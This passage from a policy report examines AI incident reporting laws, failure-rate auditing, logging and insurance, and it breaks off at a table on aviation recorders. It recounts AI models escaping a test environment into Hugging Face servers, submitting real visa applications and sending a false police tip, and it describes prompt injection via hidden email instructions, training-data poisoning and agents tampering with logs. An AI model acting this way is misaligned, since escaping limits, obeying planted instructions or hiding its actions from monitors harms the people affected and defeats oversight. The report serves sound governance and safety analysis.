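A duty to report counts can therefore punish the companies that look hardest for failures, especially if regulators publish the counts or base penalties on them. Stein and colleagues' warning about under-detection applies to far more than misuse. A provider could improve its figures without falsifying anything, by raising the threshold at which a monitor flags an exchange or by not building the monitor. Consumer Reports wants the duty to cover any manufacturer with the technical ability to receive data or monitor its vehicles' performance. That would make it harder for a company to ignore data it could already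 collect, but a company could still avoid the duty by never building the capability.

### Measuring detection as well as failures

The easiest remedy is for providers to report how they detect failures alongside the number they find. They could list which monitors they use, how much of the traffic these cover and when the settings changed. When a provider introduces a better monitor, it could run the old one on the same traffic for a while. If the old monitor still finds 20 failures per million and the new one finds 60, the increase is due to better detection. This comparison doesn't show how many failures both monitors miss. Details about the monitors could help attackers, so providers would have to share some of them with the regulator or auditor in confidence.

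An auditor could estimate how many failures the monitors miss by drawing a random sample of all traffic, including exchanges that no monitor flagged, and having people check each one. This works well for common failures. If one exchange in 100 fails, a sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. If only 100 in a million fail, the same sample would contain one failure on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

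The auditor can find more failures by sampling more heavily where they are likely. Suppose 2% of conversations end in a payment and 90% of failures occur in those conversations. A sample of 10,000 payment conversations would contain about 45 failures. The auditor would then adjust for payments being a small share of traffic. It would also need a separate sample to look for failures elsewhere, such as refunds the agent wrongly refused.

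This works only if the records exist and the auditor, not the provider, chooses the sample. Under zero data retention, the auditor might have to take the sample from the customer's systems. The auditor would often need the customer's help anyway, to check refunds against the shop's policy. Funding is also a problem. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be low quality without the right incentives.

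*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the company that runs a system usually has the best data on its use and failures, but also has an interest in the result. For example, Waymo could compare its crashes over 7.14 million driverless miles with those of human drivers because it had its own mileage data. Lin and colleagues don't think such studies are invalid, but they recommend that companies disclose their methods and that outsiders audit or repeat the analysis, with controlled access to the data.

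Auditors can also measure the detection rate directly by planting known failures without telling the monitoring team. For example, they could set up a fake shop whose agent pays a refund that breaks the shop's policy. If the monitors catch 300 of 500 planted failures, the detection rate is 60%, give or take about four percentage points. Dividing the 60 reported failures per million by 60% gives an estimate of 100 actual failures per million. A provider that detected 20% of failures and reported 20 per million would get the same estimate, so worse monitoring would not make it look safer.

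The correction is accurate only if the monitors catch planted cases at the same rate as real failures. If the planted cases are too obvious, the monitors might catch 90% of them but only 60% of real failures, and the estimate would be 67 per million instead of 100. Auditors could make the test more realistic by basing cases on failures that customers reported after the monitors had missed them. This would still test only for known kinds of failure, whereas a random sample can reveal new ones. Both methods also take preparation. Lin and colleagues point out that data on use and failures may be impossible to recover later if a company doesn't collect it from the start.

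## Which incident reports and audits the law already requires

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States require companies to report individual incidents that are serious enough, and from 2028 Illinois will also require annual audits. They don't require companies to measure their failure rates in any of the ways described above. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting mandatory for general-purpose AI. California, New York and Illinois now require it too, under laws that closely resemble one another.

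| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents: death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National regulators |
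| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
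| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

### The EU's two reporting duties

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the models inside them. Article 73's reporting duty applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider is any company that develops such a system and sells it under its own name, so it is often an application developer rather than the company that trained the model. If screening software unlawfully rejected women, Article 73 would require the firm that sold the software to report it, but would require nothing from the company behind the underlying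 model.

Article 72 requires the same firms to monitor their systems after sale by collecting and analysing data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. Some of this data may come from deployers. This duty is the closest these laws come to requiring deployment telemetry, but firms have to share the data only if a regulator asks for it.

The EU has postponed many of its rules on high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for one of them, a duty on certain deployers to assess the effect on fundamental rights. Article 73 depends on the same high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect on systems such as hiring software before then. The law firm Freshfields notes that the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 doesn't cover the separate duty in Article 55.

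Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, from act legal, quotes the requirement that providers "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act sets no number of days for these reports. The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to demonstrate compliance, allows two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Providers then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident.

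The code also calls for incident reports to include the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause and any near misses that seem connected. The AI Office therefore learns of a near miss only after a serious incident has followed it.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. By the end of that month it had sent formal information requests to more than 30 providers, according to Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). These requests could matter more for telemetry than incident reports, because the Commission can ask for information it needs to check compliance even if nobody has reported an incident. But a single request doesn't give a regulator the regular figures it would need to follow a trend.

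### What counts as a critical safety incident

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
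- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

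These thresholds are very high. If an agent stole $900 million on its own and nobody was hurt, its developer would not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer in the way the act describes. In the EU, the same theft would very likely count as serious harm to property. A near miss could qualify only under the deception category, because the other categories require actual harm.

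The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies these definitions but sets a stricter deadline. California gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours from when they either determine that one has happened or know enough to reasonably believe so. New York's wording makes it harder to put off a report until an internal investigation is over.

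A developer reporting to either state only has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. It doesn't have to give the model version, the number of people affected, the date it discovered the incident, or any logs. New York could require more without a new law, because the act lets the office write rules on additional reporting, including information about what happened after an incident.

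Both states also require large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries give the states some view of the internal systems that Kwon and Casper worried about. But they consist of the company's own conclusions, and a state official would have no usage data to check them against.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of its revenue. New York can fine up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both states require every frontier developer to report incidents but penalize only large developers for failing to do so. EU fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious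 AI Incidents*.

### Illinois's independent audits

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Its reporting rules are close to New York's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the developers operate nationwide.

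Illinois goes further than the other two by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The law firm Cooley says the auditor must have relevant expertise and no specified conflicts of interest. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, assesses its internal controls and identifies any material deviations. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must give it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, and publish a summary and a redacted version.

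The audit tests whether the developer complies with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework. An auditor could confirm that a developer has a process for identifying critical safety incidents without finding out how many incidents the process misses. Measuring that would require random samples of traffic or planted failures, and a developer whose framework promises neither could presumably pass without them. Still, the auditor will check facts that the other two states accept without verification.

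### The federal government's demand for disclosure

No US federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Some general laws require companies to disclose particular consequences. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require companies to notify people of breaches that expose certain kinds of personal information. A company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it finds in testing if that behaviour has not leaked data, hurt consumers or cost investors money. A bill before Congress would require such reports.

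On 9 October 2026, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and remedy them. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, so it is not yet clear what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

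The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two federal security agencies then published practices for handling incidents when companies train and test agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes their definition of a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator has set. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, unless an attacker's instructions were the main cause. The agencies also define a "control near miss" as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and they have set up channels for companies to report both. Their definition of an incident is much broader than any state's, but the practices are voluntary.

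Outside audits are also voluntary at the federal level. In September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) classifies the accord as self-governance, in which the companies commit to four layers of controls and audits.

### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and accessed the servers of Hugging Face, a startup that runs a platform for sharing models and datasets. California officials said the incident fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, so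 the only reporting category that could still apply was deception, which requires evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta are more doubtful. They point out that the break-in caused no death or injury, didn't disrupt critical infrastructure or infringe fundamental rights, and did no serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines say that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines aren't binding, so a company could argue that the Act itself didn't require it to report a similar break-in.

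A company could also argue that the AI Act didn't yet apply to its model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Huxiu argues that this leaves room to dispute whether the reporting duties cover a model still in internal testing, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began. The US state laws avoid this problem because they cover frontier models whether or not the developer has released them, but they set a high threshold for harm.

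According to Huxiu, safety experts who investigated the incident found that OpenAI's team had noticed unusual communications during testing in May and let training continue. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, an outside reader might have asked in May why training was continuing.

The AI Office considered the notification insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU and what the companies have changed. OpenAI filed no formal report about another incident, which concerned RubyGems, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office still knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

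### Anthropic's models act on live websites

Anthropic disclosed several incidents on 9 October. In one, it had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. In another incident, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of about two months.

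Neither incident appears to meet any state's definition of a critical safety incident, because nobody was hurt and the models seem to have been trying to finish a task, not to deceive Anthropic. The EU definition would also be hard to meet. As Hoefer observes, the visa applications do look like a control incident under the federal practices. That definition fits best, but companies don't have to follow those practices.

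The false tip also shows that neither law's deadline limits how long a developer can take to notice an incident. If the tip had been a critical safety incident, California's 15 days would have started in late September, when Anthropic found it. A report in early October would probably have been on time, although the tip dated from July. New York's 72-hour limit would have been tighter, but it also depends on what the developer knows. Since developers don't have to report the date of discovery, the state might not be able to tell whether a late report was due to slow detection or slow disclosure.

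Other companies were slow to disclose incidents in 2026. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month before telling Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later said it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. Outsiders found some incidents first. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Transluce, a research lab, told Canada's government in September about apparent attempts by AI agents to hack a government website in May and June. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to any company.

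Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the US states' reporting threshold. If they are right, the public learned about these events from companies' voluntary disclosures, journalists and outside researchers rather than through state reporting laws.

### What the reports leave out

None of these laws requires providers to send regulators regular data on how much people use their models. Under the AI Act, the number of registered users is one of the criteria the Commission considers when deciding whether a model poses a systemic risk, but a figure used once to classify a model is of little use for calculating an incident rate. From January 2027, California must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents. The law doesn't require that report to include usage figures, so readers won't be able to calculate a rate from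 it.

The reports also leave out ordinary failures, however many people they affect. No state would count 200,000 wrongly refused $60 refunds as a critical safety incident, because the shoppers' total loss is far below $1 billion. A refund agent is also unlikely to count as a high-risk system in the EU. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Those changes would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably the visa applications, but they would do little to cover the refused refunds.

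Insurers don't receive the reports, because California's and New York's laws provide for passing them only to other parts of government. Hoefer suggests that insurers could learn from detailed incident records which controls reduce risk. Leaving insurers out is odd in New York, where the department that will receive the reports also supervises insurance companies. In both states, an insurer could report a critical safety incident, as any member of the public can, but would have no right to read the developer's own report of it.

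These laws don't stop developers from sharing their reports. An insurer that covers a developer could require copies as a condition of the policy, but the retailer's insurer has no contract with the developer through which to require them. The retailer may not hear about the incident either, because neither state requires the developer to warn its customers. From 2028, insurers will at least be able to read the redacted Illinois audits.

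### Should incident reports be confidential?

California and New York both exempt critical safety incident reports from their public-records laws. California's legislature explains in the act that publishing the reports could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with. This concern is reasonable, because a precise account of how a model escaped its test environment could help someone repeat the attack before other companies had fixed the same weakness.

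Confidentiality may also encourage companies to be more candid. Hoefer notes that a good report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. Confidentiality also makes it harder to rank companies by their raw number of incidents, which would unfairly favour companies that are poor at detecting them.

But an exemption from public-records requests doesn't protect a company from the government. The attorney general in each state can sue over violations, and New York's office must consider passing reports on to its attorney general. A company that fears legal action still has a reason to write as little as the law allows. Safe harbours, which GovAI recommends testing, would address that fear more directly than secrecy does, by giving companies some legal protection in return for early and candid reports.

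Secrecy also means that other developers can't check their own models for the same fault, businesses can't decide whether to switch off an affected agent, and the public can't judge whether the regulator responded well. Annual summaries are a weak substitute, partly because so few companies are large enough to train frontier models that an agency may have to remove most of the useful detail to keep a handful of incidents anonymous.

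The safety argument for withholding information is much stronger in the first few days than a year later, and stronger for the method of an attack than for the fact that it happened. But the two states' exemptions cover the entire report and have no end date. Illinois handles audits more sensibly, by giving officials the full report and the public a redacted one. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in also suggests that companies can safely publish a good deal. OpenAI released a technical report and allowed an outside investigation. GovAI credits limited, voluntary investigations like this one with concrete lessons, although they left important questions open.

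An insurer doesn't need a full report to estimate how many of its policyholders a fault might affect. It mainly needs to know which model version failed, when, and roughly how. An agency could usually release these facts once the developer had fixed the fault, without explaining how to reproduce it. But the agency might not have them all, because neither California nor New York requires the developer to name the model version.

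## Which logs an investigator needs after a failure

A regulator can learn from an incident report that an agent went wrong, but an investigator needs records made while the agent was running to find out why. Suppose the refund agent pays 5,000 refunds of $60 over one weekend, none of them owed, and the retailer loses $300,000. The provider may have released a worse model, the developer may have made a mistake, or fraudsters may have found a message that fools the agent. The investigator has to reconstruct the event to determine which explanation is right.

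| Question | Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which refunds were false? | Payment ledger and order history, with an identifier that links each payment to an agent run | Retailer |
| Which model handled them? | Exact model version and settings | Host or provider |
| What standing instructions did it have? | System prompt in force that weekend | Developer |
| What did the shoppers write? | Inputs | Developer and host |
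| What else did the model read? | Retrieved documents, such as the refund policy | Developer |
| What did the agent do? | Tool calls, with amounts, results and errors | Developer |
| Did anybody approve it? | Approvals, with the reviewer's name and the time | Retailer or developer |
| What did the model answer? | Outputs, and the model's written reasoning if available | Developer and host |
| What had changed recently? | Logs of configuration changes | Each company, for its own part |

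In this invented case, the ledger shows that the false refunds began at 9 a.m. on Saturday. The model version hadn't changed for three weeks, so a new release is an unlikely cause. The shoppers' messages look ordinary, so fraud is unlikely too. The tool records show that the retailer's order system began rejecting lookups at 9 a.m. because a sale had pushed the agent over its request limit. From then on, the agent received an error message instead of a purchase date. The change log shows that on Thursday the developer had added a line to the system prompt telling the agent to give customers the benefit of the doubt. The agent had no date to check, so it paid. The refunds didn't need a person's approval because each was below the $200 limit.

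If the developer hadn't logged the tool errors, the investigator would have seen a model refunding old kettles for no apparent reason, and would probably have blamed the model. Without a log of changes to the prompt, the investigator might have blamed the order system alone, even though the agent had simply asked shoppers to wait when lookups failed during earlier sales.

The developer and the retailer hold most of the decisive records in this case. The provider holds only a few, but they are hard to replace because only the company running the model can confirm which version answered.

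### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a framework for sorting causes like these. It treats an incident as the end of a chain of causes, an approach borrowed from fields such as aviation.

System factors are features of the agent that stay the same across uses. They include the training and feedback data, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the program around the model that assembles its inputs and runs its tool calls. The retailer's agent had two such faults, the new line in the prompt and scaffolding that let a payment go ahead without a purchase date.

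Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, including how the user defines the task, which tools the agent has and what information it receives. In this case, the order lookup was unavailable. Ezell and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a support agent gives generic advice because a limit on requests stops it from retrieving a customer's order history.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carries out the task, and Ezell and colleagues divide them into four stages. If the refund agent overlooked the error message, it failed at observation. If it took the error to mean that the order was recent, it failed at understanding. If it recognised that the date was missing but paid anyway, it failed at decision-making. If it sent a correct refund twice, it failed at execution. These labels describe visible behaviour, and Ezell and colleagues don't assume that an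 agent thinks like a person.

Each explanation suggests a different repair. The retailer could raise the limit on lookups, or the developer could block any payment that lacks a date. Blocking the payment is probably better, because it would work no matter why the date was missing.

Ezell and colleagues also set out which records help identify each type of cause. System prompts, scaffolding logs and change logs help identify system factors. User prompts, web pages and details of the tools, including their errors, help identify contextual factors. The model's reasoning, its answers and actions, and data such as timestamps help identify cognitive errors. The written reasoning is useful but unreliable, because it doesn't always match how the model reached its answer. Training that penalises a model for writing about bad behaviour can also teach it to hide that behaviour.

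Public information is often too thin to explain why an AI system failed. In 2025, researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that Microsoft's filters had missed the instructions, but they could not tell whether Copilot mistook them for a user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and Copilot's reasoning.

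Even with good change logs, an investigator may not be able to identify a single cause. After the GPT-4o update that made the model overly flattering, OpenAI wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination.

Investigating attacks on agents requires more records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what companies should document. The list adds everything the agent reads from and writes to its memory, messages between agents, and whose identity and permissions the agent used for each tool call. An attacker might plant a false note in the refund agent's memory in March that causes no payments until October. A log of October's conversations would show the payments but not who planted the note.

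The autonomy an agent has in practice can differ from what its designers intended. A shop might require staff to approve large refunds, but if a clerk approves 300 in ten minutes, the agent is in effect deciding alone. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls don't capture such breakdowns between people and AI. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* recommends recording who the reviewer was, what authority they had, what should have made them intervene and what they did when the system behaved abnormally.

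### What each investigator can find out

An investigator's conclusions depend on which records they can access. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes three levels of access. White-box access includes the model's weights and training data, and an investigator who has it usually works for the provider. Grey-box access covers a deployment's logs, prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, but not the model's internals. The retailer and its developer have this level of access. An outside regulator usually starts with black-box access, which covers only inputs, outputs and timing.

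Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a fictional case in which a financial adviser's AI agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The provider traces the steering, with high confidence, to poisoned examples in the model's fine-tuning data. The adviser's firm shows that a suspicious document in its database doesn't reproduce the behaviour by itself and that its policy checks ran as configured, which supports a medium-confidence conclusion. The regulator can show that the agent repeatedly behaved harmfully, but can't tell whether the cause was in the model or in what it read. The provider has also updated the model by the time the regulator investigates.

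"High confidence" seems generous, since Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce, and they haven't tested their procedure on a set of real investigations. But their main point is sound. Someone with only grey-box access could solve the weekend refund case, whereas only the provider could find poisoned training data.

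They also rank evidence by how quickly it disappears, so that investigators know what to collect first. The chip's working memory is lost first, sometimes before a request has finished. Next is the context window, the full text the model received. It is usually lost when the request ends, so investigators can recover it only if the developer was already logging it. Network traffic and the server's memory follow, then logs, document databases and agent memory. Model weights and training data last longest, but usually only the provider has them.

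Rerunning the model is an imperfect substitute for a log, because the same input can produce a different answer and a provider may change or retire a model without telling its customers. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, timestamped record that ties a particular output to the model version, configuration and retrieved documents behind it. A provider could supply the part of this record about the model without revealing any conversation to an outsider.

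### Who pays when a policy excludes model failures

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude failures of the underlying model, but they call the exclusion "effectively unenforceable" without logging requirements. If the retailer claims for its $300,000 loss, the insurer has to decide whether the model or the developer's work caused it. Without logs, the insurer has little evidence beyond the retailer's own account.

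Trout and colleagues suggest that the claims adjuster rerun the prompts on the model without the developer's scaffolding. The adjuster would also check any fine-tuning data, the documents the agent retrieved, and whether the system prompt put inappropriate pressure on the model. Suppose the adjuster reruns 200 of the false refunds on the same model version and supplies the correct purchase dates. If the model still decides in 150 of them that a four-month-old kettle falls within a two-month limit, the fault is probably in the model and the exclusion applies. If it gets 198 right, the fault is probably downstream and the insurer pays. The adjuster needs the original prompts and the model version to run this test.

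The parties would still dispute the weekend case, because the model approved refunds without evidence that the retailer owed them, but only after the lookup failed and the prompt encouraged generosity. Logs can show all three events, but the policy has to state how much the model must have contributed for the exclusion to apply. Trout and colleagues therefore want narrow wording, such as an exclusion for false statements that originate in the model.

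The insurer must usually prove that an exclusion applies, so missing logs help the policyholder. A retailer with poor records could be paid for an excluded loss because the insurer couldn't show what caused it. The insurer can avoid this by making adequate logging a condition of cover. It wouldn't need to examine the logs often, since Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify such tests.

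Logs also affect how many losses the insurer counts. If the policy has a deductible of $10,000 per loss and each of the 5,000 false refunds is a separate loss, the insurer pays nothing. If they all count as one loss, it pays $290,000. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify what makes AI failures related, such as one bad dataset. The retailer would then need records showing that the refunds had the same cause.

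### How long to keep the records

Logs are useful only if they still exist when somebody discovers the failure. Anthropic took about two months to detect the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not properly investigate an incident detected that late. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. They recommend longer periods where failures are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent can spend a user's money.

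Text is cheap to store, so cost is a weak reason for a shop to delete it early. If each of the clothes shop's 2 million conversations a year takes up 100 kilobytes, a year of logs would take up 200 gigabytes and cost $4 a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. Screenshots and long coding sessions take up much more space. Agents often resend the whole conversation at every step, so developers should store only what is new. Securing and searching the logs would probably cost more than storing them. Pustozerova and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied in depth how to balance the value of the evidence against storage, processing and data protection. Keeping the logs longer also prolongs the privacy risk to the people in them.

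Zero data retention removes the provider's copy of the content, but the developer can still keep one. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may make a thorough investigation impossible, and suggest that strict eligibility rules could at least reduce misuse. For the refund agent, the developer's log would be enough for most purposes. The main loss could be the model's reasoning, which people outside the provider often can't see.

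The developer needs to save the text of any web page the agent reads and the time the agent read it. Trout and colleagues point out that such content may change or disappear, and the insured company has no control over it. Suppose the agent reads a kettle manufacturer's recall notice in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to refund every order. If the attacker removes the instruction the next day, an investigator who has only the page's address will find a harmless notice. For the retailer's own policy documents, a version number is enough as long as the retailer keeps the old versions.

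### How to detect altered logs

A company may have a reason to alter its logs after a costly failure. A technique called hash chaining makes later changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length. Changing one character of the text produces a completely different string, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly find another text that produces the same string.

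1. The logging program hashes the first entry, such as "refund of $60 at 9:02".
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and hashes the two together.
3. It repeats this for every new entry, so each hash depends on all the entries before it.
4. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to an outsider, such as an auditor.

If somebody later changes $60 to $6, that entry's hash and every hash after it no longer match. The company could recalculate them all, but the results would differ from the auditor's copy. The same check exposes deleted or inserted entries. Without the auditor's copy, a company could rewrite the whole chain unnoticed, and even with it, entries from the last hour are unprotected. The auditor receives only hashes, so it doesn't have to see any customer's messages.

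Hash chaining can show that somebody altered a record after the outsider received the hash, but not that the record was complete or true to begin with. If the developer's program writes "approved by staff" when nobody has looked, the chain will preserve the false statement. If the program never logs a refund, the chain will have no gap to reveal the omission. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that compromised agents may manipulate logs, and that attackers who know the reporting rules may design attacks that leave no trace in the reports. They regard completeness as an unsolved problem.

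An investigator can find some of these gaps by comparing the log with records that the agent and developer don't control. If the bank's records show 5,000 refunds and the log has only 4,600, the log is missing 400. The investigator can check for missing conversations in a similar way, using the host's count of requests. Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider could in principle keep a hash of each request and answer without the text. An investigator could then check whether the developer's copy was genuine, although customers might object that keeping even a hash breaks the agreement.

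### The EU's logging duties

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring the system after sale, and to the deployer's own monitoring. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that search for a face in a database. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result.

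Under Article 19 of the EU AI Act, the provider of the high-risk system must keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Each company must keep only the logs under its control. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

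These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to the National Law Review include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. They begin on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

The three articles wouldn't normally cover the retailer's refund agent because it isn't a high-risk system. They also impose no logging duty on the company that trained the underlying model unless it provides the high-risk system itself. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires a firm that sells a high-risk system, such as hiring software, to have a written agreement with its model supplier. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the firm needs to comply with the Act. The firm could use it to secure notice of model changes, though the regulation doesn't mention logs specifically.

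Pustozerova and colleagues note that, even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't specify what to record about tool calls, changes to memory or delegation between agents. They add that keeping logs for six months may be too short to discover an attack that builds up gradually. In the earlier example, a false note planted in March could have disappeared from the logs before it caused any payments in October.

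### Keeping a log and handing it over

The EU AI Act's *Article 21* requires the provider of a high-risk system to give public authorities access to the logs under its control when they make a reasoned request. This right of access is separate from the duty to keep logs, which doesn't entitle anyone else to read them. Authorities must treat the logs as confidential, and deployers must also cooperate with authorities. As first passed, the EU AI Act (2024) also lets a national regulator ask the AI Office for help if it can't get the information it needs about an underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant.

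It makes sense to require companies to keep more records than they have to disclose, because nobody knows in advance which conversations will matter, and an investigator may need only a few of them. Ezell and colleagues would include the exact model version, basic information about the tools and redacted extracts in an incident report, and give the complete logs only to investigators who ask for them. Pustozerova and colleagues add another reason to limit disclosure, which is that an attacker could deliberately cause a reportable incident to force a company to reveal confidential information.

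A right to demand logs is of little use without a duty to keep them, because a company that fears disclosure could record less. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence. They recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured report before settling a major claim.

The EU articles give insurers and private auditors no right of access, so they have to rely on contracts. The retailer's insurer can require the retailer to keep logs and produce them after a loss, and the retailer can require the same of its developer. But a retailer that bought its agent from a software firm may have no contract with the model's provider, and without one it can't require the provider to confirm which model version was running that weekend.

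## What flight recorders and crash reporting show

Aviation and road transport settled many of these questions years ago, including what a machine must record, who may read the record and what they may use it for. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation*, argue that AI systems need a "flight data recorder". Murdick ran a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and Vogel heads a nonprofit that promotes AI governance. They propose that companies report high-risk incidents and that a confidential scheme let people report other problems without punishment, but they don't propose a recorder. Aviation divides recording and reporting among four separate systems with different rules, though people often lump these ideas together.

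| System | What it holds | Who may open it | Purpose | Protection |
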